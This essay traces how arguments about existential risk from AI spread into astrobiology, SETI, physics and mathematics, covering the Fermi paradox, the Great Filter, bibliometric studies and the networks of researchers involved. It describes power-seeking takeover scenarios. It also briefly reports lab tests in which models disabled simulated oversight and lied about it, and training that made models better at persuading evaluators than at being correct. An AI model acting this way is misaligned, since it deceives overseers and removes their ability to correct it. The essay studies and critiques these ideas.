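# How arguments about AI catastrophe spread into astrobiology, physics and other disciplines

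## What is the argument for AI catastrophe, and what is the puzzle of the silent sky?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since about 2000, philosophers, computer scientists and others have argued in print that advanced artificial intelligence poses such a risk. Their arguments have also appeared in journals of astronautics, astrobiology, physics, cosmology, complex systems, economics and medicine. An older puzzle in the space sciences is that the Galaxy seems to have room for many civilisations, yet astronomers have found no trace of any. Some writers have since linked the two by suggesting that civilisations tend to build AI and then fall silent.

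A catastrophe can be existential without killing anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, counts a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime among the existential risks because it would end humanity's chance of a good future, as an asteroid impact could. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or severe harm to a large share of humanity, so a pandemic that killed a third of the world's people would qualify even if the survivors rebuilt everything.

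### The argument about AI

There are many versions of the argument. Most need something like these five premises:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability.
2. High ability does not guarantee good goals.
3. Many different goals give a system reason to gain resources and resist interference.
4. Competition between developers shortens testing.
5. Losing control of such a system could be irreversible.

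A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. The case for expecting one rests on hardware and precedent. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be lethal, points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the example favors the argument. But the argument for catastrophe does not require superintelligence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assumes only systems that can beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (research, strategy, engineering, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how holding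 power would help those plans.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a highly intelligent system need not have good goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which doesn't determine what the ends are. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis concerns what is possible and doesn't predict what developers are likely to build.

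Judging how likely a catastrophe is requires looking at how AI systems are trained. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, describes two ways it can arise. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at being correct. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent walked past it to the old spot.

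The argument for danger depends on a claim about resources, which Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. The machine that calculates pi will calculate more digits if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it gets smarter, builds better technology and acquires more computers and energy. The same holds for almost any other final goal, so one can guess at a system's intermediate aims without knowing its final one. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. An agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had nothing to lose by acquiring them. Humans are relevant to such a system as potential threats and as matter it could use.

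The premise about competition rests on ordinary commercial incentives. Companies racing to release products have to trade speed against safety work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that firms deploying AI may come under pressure to skimp on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop.

Carlsmith compares AI with a nuclear accident to explain why an AI catastrophe might be irreversible. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. A strategically capable AI system whose goals conflicted with ours would work against anyone trying to stop it, and if it won, there might be no second attempt.

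Carlsmith divides his version of the argument into six steps, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplies the probabilities he assigns them. He arrived at roughly a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Multiplying six probabilities can give a low result even when each step is likely, so someone who found each step 60 per cent likely would also end up just under 5 per cent. MIRI, starting from much the same ideas, regards human extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

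### Where the argument is weakest

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the argument from instrumental convergence by separating three claims. He largely accepts the first, that power would help agents with many different goals. The second is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He argues that a machine might be similar. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

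Thorstad is partly right. Bostrom does slide from "useful for many goals" to "likely to be pursued", and a defender of the argument needs to give some reason to think the flaws left by training will be severe. But Thorstad may be asking for more than the argument needs. He wants it shown that a *wide range* of agents would seek catastrophic power, whereas Carlsmith's premise is that *some* deployed systems would, and that their power-seeking would add up. One of Thorstad's illustrations is also weak. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living human a tumour in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. That shows the model can produce the right answer, but under the orthogonality thesis, a system could understand what people want and still pursue something else.

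Much the same reply works against a popular objection from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose reasoning *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into separate premises. Andreessen sees a contradiction in machines that are clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to be derailed by a bug or a blindly followed rule. There is no contradiction if the fault is in the machines' goal rather than their intelligence. His other objection, that the argument is unfalsifiable, has more force against vague versions than against Carlsmith's. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly so that many of his readers would live to see whether he was right.

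When researchers running laboratory tests gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This behaviour fits the argument's prediction, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers had set out to elicit it. Other critics question different premises. Thorstad mentions doubts about whether sufficiently powerful systems are feasible by 2070, what kind of disempowerment would follow, and whether a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Until recently most such criticism appeared in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that it had received little academic attention.

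How many AI researchers accept the argument depends a good deal on how they are asked. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that the median estimate of the chance of an outcome like human extinction was 5 per cent for most wordings of the question and 10 per cent for one. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part and told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions assumed the doomers' point of view. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that existential risk did not make the top ten when researchers could name their worries in their own words. These findings are compatible, since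 a person can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about something happening this year.

Alarm had grown by late 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The evidence from testing was thinner. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concluded that current models may have some of the properties relevant to loss of control, but rated its overall plausibility as weak. It attributed this rating to immature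 testing methods and did not treat it as a sign of low risk.

AI could also contribute to catastrophe while doing what its users ask. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists malicious uses that range from ordinary crime and manipulation to cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. Separately, states could use AI to design or direct new weapons, or rely on it for decisions made too quickly for commanders to think them through, and either could make a large war more likely or more deadly. Thorstad's objections don't apply to malicious use or war, because neither requires a misaligned AI. But both are less direct routes to extinction than misalignment, since people who misuse a tool usually intend to survive.

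### The silent sky

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi was at lunch with colleagues at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, when he asked, in one version of the story, "Where is everybody?" He meant extraterrestrials. He never published anything on the question, but others developed it into the Fermi paradox, the tension between the many places where civilisations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. Bostrom estimates that the Galaxy has on the order of 100 billion stars and that the observable universe has as many galaxies. Distance doesn't explain much of the absence, because a civilisation could send out self-replicating probes. Each probe would land on a planet or asteroid, mine it, build copies of itself and launch them onward. Such probes could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or within perhaps twenty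 million at a hundredth. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so civilisations around them could have had time to do this.

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, works mainly by telescope. Its practitioners look for technosignatures, meaning observable traces of technology such as radio signals or the waste heat of enormous structures. To organise the discussion of how many senders there might be, the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation in 1961:

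N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy now. The factors on the right are:

- R, the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year;
- fp, the fraction of those stars that have planets;
- ne, the number of planets in each such system where life could survive;
- fl, the fraction of those planets on which life appears;
- fi, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence appears;
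- fc, the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology detectable from afar;
- L, the number of years for which they stay detectable.

Suppose the factors before L multiply to one new detectable civilisation every ten years. The Galaxy then holds about ten at any moment if each lasts a century, and 100,000 if each lasts a million years. Because the number is so sensitive to L, people have proposed catastrophes that would keep L short. In 2024, the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that AI does this.

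Nobody has measured fl, fi, fc or L. Scientists at the first SETI meeting guessed that there were between a thousand and a hundred million civilisations in the galaxy, while the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler later put the average at well under one per galaxy. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord have argued that uncertainty this wide leaves a substantial chance of finding nobody, so the silence isn't much of a paradox.

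In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) treated the puzzle as a warning. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly across the universe: the right star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humanity has reached, and the explosion of colonies. As far as anyone can see, nothing has completed all nine, so at least one step must be far harder than it looks. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for the step or steps that stop nearly everything.

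Humanity's prospects depend on where the filter sits. If the hard part was getting from chemistry to cells, humans have already been lucky and may have a long future. If all the steps so far were easy, the hard one is still to come, and humanity has no obvious reason to expect better luck than everyone who failed at it before. Hanson concludes that the easier it was to get this far, the worse the prospects from here, so evidence of life elsewhere would be bad news.

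The time a step took can help separate hard steps from easy ones, but it cannot show how hard a step was. Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, when the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The burglar will nearly always fail. In the rare runs where he succeeds, the last three locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the third of these is a hundred times harder than the first. Meeting a deadline requires all the hard steps to be finished in time, and in the runs that do so, they take about equally long. Hanson counted about five roughly equal gaps between major changes in the fossil record, which is the pattern that several hard steps in the past would produce. He also acknowledged that changes in the environment, such as the arrival of an oxygen-rich atmosphere, make the record harder to interpret.

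Bostrom therefore hoped that probes to Mars would find no signs of life. If life had started there independently of life on Earth, it must have started millions of times across the Galaxy, and the origin of life could not be the filter. Fossils of vertebrates would be far worse, because they would rule out nearly all the early steps as the filter. Humanity's own existence provides no such evidence, because anyone who can ask the question must live on a planet where intelligence arose, whether that happens often or only once.

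To be a plausible filter, a danger also has to stop almost every civilisation. Asteroids and supervolcanoes don't qualify because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. Bostrom thought a better candidate would be a technology that virtually all advanced civilisations discover and that ruins almost all of them. His list of existential risks already included superintelligence with destructive goals.

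The expansion objection is that the premise which makes AI look most dangerous also makes it a poor explanation of the silent sky. Bostrom himself argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason, under an extremely wide range of goals, to send self-replicating probes in every direction and harvest what they reached. Such a machine would destroy its makers and then spread visibly through space.

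### How peer review works

Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by outside specialists before a journal accepts it. An editor first rejects the many submissions that don't suit the journal, then sends the rest to referees, often two or three, who usually work unpaid and anonymously. The referees report on whether the methods are sound, whether the paper adds anything and what needs fixing. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision, which may go back to the same referees. Editors usually choose referees from the journal's own field because they know who is competent there, can find names among past authors and the paper's references, and need the paper to satisfy readers in that field. This suits work within one discipline. When a paper about AI and the Fermi paradox reaches an astronautics journal, however, its referees may be able to check the astronomy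 but have read nothing about instrumental convergence.

Several of the texts that such papers build on did not go through peer review at a journal. Hanson posted his essay online, Bostrom wrote *Where Are They?* for the magazine MIT Technology Review, and Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Bostrom did publish *The Superintelligent Will* in a journal, Minds and Machines, and he thanks three anonymous referees in its last footnote.

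## Who carried the arguments into other fields, and how far did they get?

### How large is the literature?

The best measurement of how far these ideas have spread covers all existential and global catastrophic risks, including AI. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, for every document containing the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437 and kept 1,105, discarding documents that had few ties to the rest or were about something else. The number of documents published each year grew from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It dipped in 2020, perhaps because people who would have written about other catastrophes were busy with COVID-19.

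That is fast growth from almost nothing, but a field that produces 150 documents a year is still small. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, Beard and Torres (2024) repeat Bostrom's complaint that scholars had published far more about dung beetles than about human extinction.

Jehn and colleagues sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. Suppose papers A and B both cite the 2002 article in which Bostrom introduced the term existential risk, as well as an obscure report on volcanic ash. If 200 documents in the collection cite the article and only two cite the report, the article adds 1/200 to the link between A and B, and the report adds 1/2. This weighting prevents a work that everybody cites from making all the papers look alike. Software then groups the documents that have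 the strongest links with one another. The grouping doesn't depend on what the papers conclude, so an attack on Bostrom and a defence of him can easily end up in the same group.

The procedure produced ten clusters of publications on the subject: foundational texts, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology), food security after disasters, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology. AI is the largest topic, with about a quarter of each year's publications, and it also comes up in nearly all the other clusters. Climate change is a close second.

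None of the ten clusters is astronomy or physics. Jehn and colleagues mention research on habitable planets only as a neighbouring field that their search did not capture. But their method is bad at detecting the spread of arguments about AI into the space sciences, because it dropped any document that shared only one reference with all the others. An article in an astronautics journal might argue that AI destroys civilisations, and cite forty works of astronomy and one book by Bostrom. Unless other papers in the collection cited the same astronomy, the method would drop it, however faithfully it repeated Bostrom's argument.

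About half of the documents had no connection to the main group, and the researchers went through these by hand. They included a 2023 preprint by Mark Bailey proposing that out-of-control technology such as AI is the Great Filter. They also included Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which is among the most careful statements of the case for worrying, so an unconnected document isn't necessarily marginal. Some documents appeared unconnected because OpenAlex had a wrong or missing list of references for them.

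A search for two phrases also misses anyone who makes the argument in other words, such as an astrobiologist who writes that machines may end civilisations. It misses most of the research on nuclear winter, which is decades older than the phrases. Much technical work on AI safety appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to collect it that found only a small fraction in ordinary academic channels. The search also returns irrelevant work, because people write about the "existential risk" facing an industry or a hospital patient.

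Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched for the same phrases in two commercial databases and found far fewer documents than the OpenAlex count. Scopus had 455 for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", while Web of Science had 244 and 76. The gap is probably because OpenAlex also searches the full text of documents when available. Authors in the United States and Britain account for 64.8 per cent of the publications in Sundaram and Mani's count and around 60 per cent in the OpenAlex count. Most of the Scopus documents come from the social sciences. Lalitha Sundaram worked on both counts, so they are not fully independent.

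The field has no journal of its own. *Futures* serves only the cluster of foundational texts, and *AI & Society* serves only the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk. Researchers therefore have to publish papers on extinction in other disciplines' journals, which must be part of the reason the arguments turn up in such unlikely places. Jehn and colleagues would like a dedicated journal, but they concede that an interdisciplinary field might do better to keep publishing in other disciplines' journals, because that builds connections.

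Their review, for example, passed two anonymous referees at *Earth System Dynamics*, an earth science journal, but it is also a study of the field by people who work in it. Several of its authors work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge or at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, two of the four organisations that it identifies as home to many of the most productive authors. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith wrote his report, funded the review. These ties don't make the counts wrong, and the authors have published their data and code, but readers might be more careful with the judgement that the field is now "firmly established".

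### Ćirković and Rees

Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astrophysicist, was involved almost from the beginning, supplying philosophers with arguments that most scientists had not yet heard of. He estimated that each century of delay in settling the Galaxy loses about 10^46 potential human lives. Beard and Torres report that Bostrom built on the idea in a 2003 paper about the losses from delay.

His main channel was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book he edited with Bostrom, which Oxford University Press published in July 2008. According to the book's official page, from the Future of Humanity Institute, twenty-six experts covered natural catastrophes, nuclear war, terrorism, global warming, biological weapons, totalitarianism, nanotechnology, AI and social collapse. This arrangement helped AI considerably, because readers interested in asteroids found it alongside other respectable topics in a university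 press book with a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees.

The book also gave the field its second name, and it remains among the most prominent works in Jehn and colleagues' data. Seth Baum, then in a geography department in Pennsylvania, reviewed it for the journal *Risk Analysis* (Baum, 2009) and told its readers that the book's editors set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Two years later he founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and he and the engineer David Denkenberger have since published more documents in the field than anyone else.

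Ćirković is also among the most productive authors, with papers in both the foundational and the AI clusters. But Jehn and colleagues place one of his papers, from 2015, with the works that criticise the case for AI risk and would give priority to dangers such as biotechnology and nuclear weapons.

Rees had started separately. His book *Our Final Century* came out in 2003, a year after Bostrom's article, and covered AI alongside engineered diseases, nanotechnology and risky physics experiments. In his lecture *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) recalled that he had given the book's title a question mark, that his British publisher removed it, and that his American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. He put the chance that civilisation would survive the century at perhaps 50 per cent. Beard and Torres call that number "of little scientific or academic value", though they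 grant that it drew attention to the subject. Their criticism is fair, because Rees did not calculate the number from anything, and he acknowledged in the lecture that human-made threats lay far outside his expertise in astronomy and space technology.

Rees gave AI much less attention in that lecture than climate change and engineered pathogens. He asked whether robots would remain docile, and suggested that a very powerful computer might have goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes". He cited the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention people ever need to make.

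Rees's more durable contribution was helping to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge in 2011 or 2012 (its own researchers give both dates). The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* names "field-building" as one of the centre's three main goals, alongside studying the risks and reducing them. In 2018 Rees and five colleagues published a paper in *Futures* that classifies global catastrophic risks by the critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads and how prevention fails. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) lists seven papers from a few months, in venues such as *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and credits the centre's workshops with helping to encourage leading machine learning researchers to write more than twenty papers on AI safety.

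### Hawking's article and Tegmark's institute

In the newspaper article *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used a Johnny Depp film as an occasion to warn that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Stephen Hawking, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, was the most famous person to take up these arguments. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force.

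They use physics once, observing that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. They then cite Good's idea that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design. They say that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can. Finally, they imagine aliens announcing that they will arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it will leave the lights on.

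This is a weak case for catastrophe. The point about physics is correct, but it shows only that superhuman machines are possible, not when they might come or what goals they would have. The article does not give the argument from instrumental convergence, or any other reason to expect bad goals. The comparison with aliens is a good one for someone who already thinks such machines are likely to arrive. But the four authors wanted more research, and a modest chance of something so large would justify that.

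They complained that little serious research was going on outside a few non-profit institutes, and they named four: CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (founded by Bostrom), MIRI, and the Future of Life Institute. When Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy (2014) announced the article, it noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all on CSER's advisory board. Tegmark was also a founder of the Future of Life Institute. The biographical note in The Independent, the British newspaper that ran the piece on 1 May 2014, listed the writers' university posts, books and prizes but left out these connections. The connections were public and not sinister, but a reader could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the article was by four eminent scientists with no ties to the institutes whose work they recommended.

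The article drew attention, but how much is hard to measure. Newspaper pieces generally lack the identifiers that OpenAlex uses, so a bibliometric search misses them.

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, isn't among the four organisations that Jehn and colleagues single out. But Tegmark wrote a technical paper on what physics implies about the goals of an AI, and at least one mathematician built on it.

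### Häggström and the Gothenburg programme

That mathematician was Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden who made his name in probability theory. In *An essential collection on AI safety and security* (2018), Häggström names Tegmark's paper and one by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro as two cornerstones of the section on machine goals in his own book. Omohundro's paper presents an early version of the idea Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

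In July 2013 Häggström, a Swedish probability theorist, recommended on his blog a 78-page survey of proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, as compulsory reading for AI researchers. In the same post he quoted a line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, about people being made of atoms that an AI could use. The line comes from Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 anthology edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. A 2014 meeting in Stockholm led to a special issue of the physics journal *Physica Scripta*, for which Häggström wrote the editorial.

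Häggström's book *Here be dragons* (2016), also published by Oxford University Press, compares the prevailing attitude to new technology with running blindfolded into a minefield. It discusses machine intelligence alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human abilities.

In 2017, Häggström brought to Sweden the people whose work he had been reading. From 1 September to 31 October, he hosted a guest programme on existential risk run by Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg, with Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute as scientific leader. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Researchers take a holistic approach to threats to humanity*, over thirty researchers were to come for at least a week each. The plans included an open workshop for about 80 people and an exercise in which officials and companies would have to cope with a collapse in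 world food production.

The workshop's thirteen speakers included Robin Hanson, who named the Great Filter; Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers described earlier; and Baum, Denkenberger and Yampolskiy (Sandberg, 2017). James Miller spoke on what the Fermi paradox implies for surviving existential risks, and Sandberg mentions further seminars on the paradox. He writes that participants also challenged some of the field's assumptions, including the idea that the reason to prevent extinction is to fill the universe with as many people as possible.

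Ten papers from the programme appeared in a 2019 issue of *Foresight*, a journal of futures studies. *Guest editorial* (Häggström and Rhodes, 2019) introduces them; Catherine Rhodes was at CSER. Miller argues that two existential risks can be better than one if they counteract each other, and his example is a Great Filter still ahead of humanity combined with a badly designed superintelligence. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue that a very rapid takeover by machines is unlikely, which would weaken several other papers in the issue. Yampolskiy's 2018 collection on AI safety contains three more chapters that their authors had discussed in Gothenburg.

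Chalmers University of Technology also paid for a follow-up project. Its description, *Studier i existentiell risk*, sets out plans to work out how observers should reason from the fact of their own existence, a problem that becomes acute with the Fermi paradox, and to scrutinise Omohundro and Bostrom's theory of what goals an AI would have. Häggström had already begun to examine that theory in a paper in *Foresight*, where he asked how well anyone can predict such a machine's goals.

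The programme helped the field, but it did less to bring the arguments into other disciplines than its setting suggests. A mathematician organised it at a technical university, but its main product was an issue of a futures journal, written largely by people who already worked on existential risk.

### One network or several discoveries?

If astronomers, physicists and a probability theorist had each concluded independently that AI might destroy humanity, their agreement would be stronger evidence of the danger than if they had all heard the idea from the same few people.

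There is a good case that scientists in other fields came to these concerns independently of Bostrom. Scientists were warning about human extinction long before anyone called it existential risk. Beard and Torres trace the tradition from the 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein to the planetary scientist Carl Sagan, who publicised the danger of nuclear winter in 1983. Good wrote about self-improving machines in 1965, and the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000 that people should give up some technologies, two years before Bostrom's article. Rees fits into this tradition. His 2014 remark about "orthogonal" goals sounds like Bostrom, but an astronomer might use that word anyway.

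The publication data also provide some support. A small group of authors wrote most of the foundational and food-security documents, but Jehn and colleagues did not find this concentration in the other clusters, including AI. Too many people have written about existential risk from AI for all of them to be close to Bostrom.

The evidence for a network is more specific. CSER lists fourteen authors for a paper in *Foresight*'s issue on the long-term future of civilisation. Eight of them were among the thirteen speakers at the Gothenburg workshop. Seven of the other nine papers in the issue were written or co-written by at least one of the fourteen, and one of them, Häggström, co-edited the issue. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of two neighbouring groups of AI researchers, treats co-authorship as better evidence of collaboration than citation,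 because people cite one another for many reasons. On that test, the Gothenburg group was one community with members from several disciplines.

Money also linked the institutes. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how a given amount of money or work can do the most good, and it favours problems that are important, solvable and neglected. AI safety scored well, partly because few people were working on it. Beard and Torres write that the movement helped found CSER and the Future of Life Institute and supported the other two institutes that Hawking and his co-authors named. They also suggest that some researchers may have kept criticisms to themselves for fear of losing resources to other causes. Gothenburg was a partial exception, since two Swedish universities organised the programme and Chalmers paid for the sequel.

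Outsiders have noticed how close the AI safety community is. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found dense personal ties, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that members would come to think alike. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp argue that a single "techno-utopian approach" dominates research on existential risk and that most people do not share its values.

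These criticisms are fair, but the network was never uniform. Luke Kemp has worked at CSER and co-wrote the bibliometric review. Torres was one of the fourteen, wrote the opening paper of the *Foresight* issue, and co-wrote the critical history. Häggström joined after reading Omohundro and Tegmark, and later published objections to the theory he had learned from them.

The most telling detail is that the description of the Chalmers project calls the theory of Omohundro and Bostrom the best and "pretty much only" theory available of what an advanced AI would want. If people in several fields had reached the same worry separately, they would probably have used different arguments, and there would be several theories to choose from. The broad fear that science might end humanity does seem to have arisen many times, but the particular argument about machines whose goals lead them to seize resources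 came from a handful of writers. It mostly reached these other fields because somebody there read them, met them or joined one of their boards. Most ideas spread this way, including correct ones, so this is no reason to think the argument false. But when Hawking, Tegmark, Rees and Häggström all express concern, a reader shouldn't count them as four separate confirmations from cosmology, physics, astronomy and mathematics.

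## What did SETI already say about dangerous machines?

Two decades before Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", SETI researchers were arguing about whether anyone would be foolish enough to build space probes that could escape their makers' control. Some researchers later came to think that most of the intelligence in the Galaxy is artificial, and a few worried that an extraterrestrial message might contain a program too dangerous to run. All three ideas developed within SETI, but by 2018 the people working on the danger of messages were taking much of their material from writers on AI risk.

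### Self-replicating probes

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that if other civilisations existed, some of them would be here. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers who never paused between voyages would cross most of the Galaxy in about 650,000 years. Even with long pauses, they would have had more than enough time. Any explanation for their absence, such as a lack of interest in travel, would have to apply to every civilisation.

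Hart's argument, however, needed crews, and keeping a crew alive between the stars is hard. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler replaced the crews with machines. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts how he drew on John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines and asked what would happen if someone sent them to the stars. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, the biologist Leonard Ornstein (1982) described using machines as a way around the expense and fragility of humanoid colonists.

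According to the quotation collection Quotewise, Tipler assumed that a species would develop a "self-replicating universal constructor with intelligence comparable to the human level", which experts expected within a century. He thought rockets no better than those of his own day could then take it through the Galaxy in less than 300 million years, at a lower initial cost than running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several hundred years. SETI depended on the hope that somebody was paying for such a beacon, and Tipler wanted the searches abandoned.

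Tipler's April 1981 comment in Physics Today provoked a batch of letters, which the newsletter Science Frontiers (1982) covered under the headline *Don't build von neumann machines*. Not all the correspondents were hostile to Tipler, and one of them, Ornstein, feared that rebuttals would revive the campaign for a search.

Carl Sagan and the mathematician William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such probes. A copying error might give a probe the ability and motive to destroy its makers' world, or might remove the limit on its reproduction. The LessWrong post *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI* summarises their argument this way and compares the result to a cancer. After 127 doublings, the descendants of a one-tonne probe would outweigh all the stars in the Galaxy.

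This resembles the modern argument about AI, but Sagan and Newman thought the danger came from mutation. Their probe starts with acceptable instructions and loses them as it copies itself, which better error-checking would help prevent. Error-checking would not help with Bostrom's machine that calculates pi, which can copy itself perfectly for a billion years and still be lethal because its goal was wrong from the start.

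Error-checking is also a reason to doubt Sagan and Newman's argument. Digital copies can be extremely accurate, so a civilisation that trusted its engineers might accept the remaining risk. A more serious difficulty is that the argument requires every civilisation to be prudent. If one in a thousand went ahead, its probes could fill the Galaxy whatever the others had decided. The LessWrong post was about Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), and the post's author noticed the paper's overlap with "friendly AI", LessWrong's name for AI with reliably good goals. Sagan and Newman had made their argument almost thirty years earlier.

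In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) judges that neither Sagan nor Tipler clearly won their debate. Sagan relied on the principle that Earth is probably nothing special, and Tipler relied on a preference for the simplest explanation. Neither principle settles how often civilisations arise or what they build.

### Berserkers

If somebody does build dangerous probes, the probes might explain the silence. David Brin, an astronomer and science fiction writer, considers this possibility in *The Great Silence* (1983), a review of the whole debate. He starts from the conclusion that spacefaring species or their "machine surrogates" should be all over the Galaxy. He extends the Drake equation with factors for how fast a species expands, how long it survives at each settlement, and whether it seeks or avoids contact.

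According to lecture notes on Brin's paper *The 'Great Silence'*, he tested explanations against what he called the non-exclusiveness assumption, the idea that diversity will prevail unless something enforces conformity. This assumption counts against any explanation that needs all aliens to behave alike. Sagan and Newman face the same difficulty.

The explanation Brin called "deadly probes" passes the test easily. Suppose that one species in 10,000 is paranoid or hates strangers, and sends out self-replicating machines that home in on radio signals and destroy whoever sent them. Life can then be common and interstellar travel easy. The sky is silent because nobody survives for long after discovering radio, and a single species needs to have launched such machines only once. Elsewhere, in *Xenology*, Brin credits the idea to physics and science fiction, and mentions the Berserkers, the killing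 machines in stories that Fred Saberhagen began publishing in 1963. The scenario is now usually named after them.

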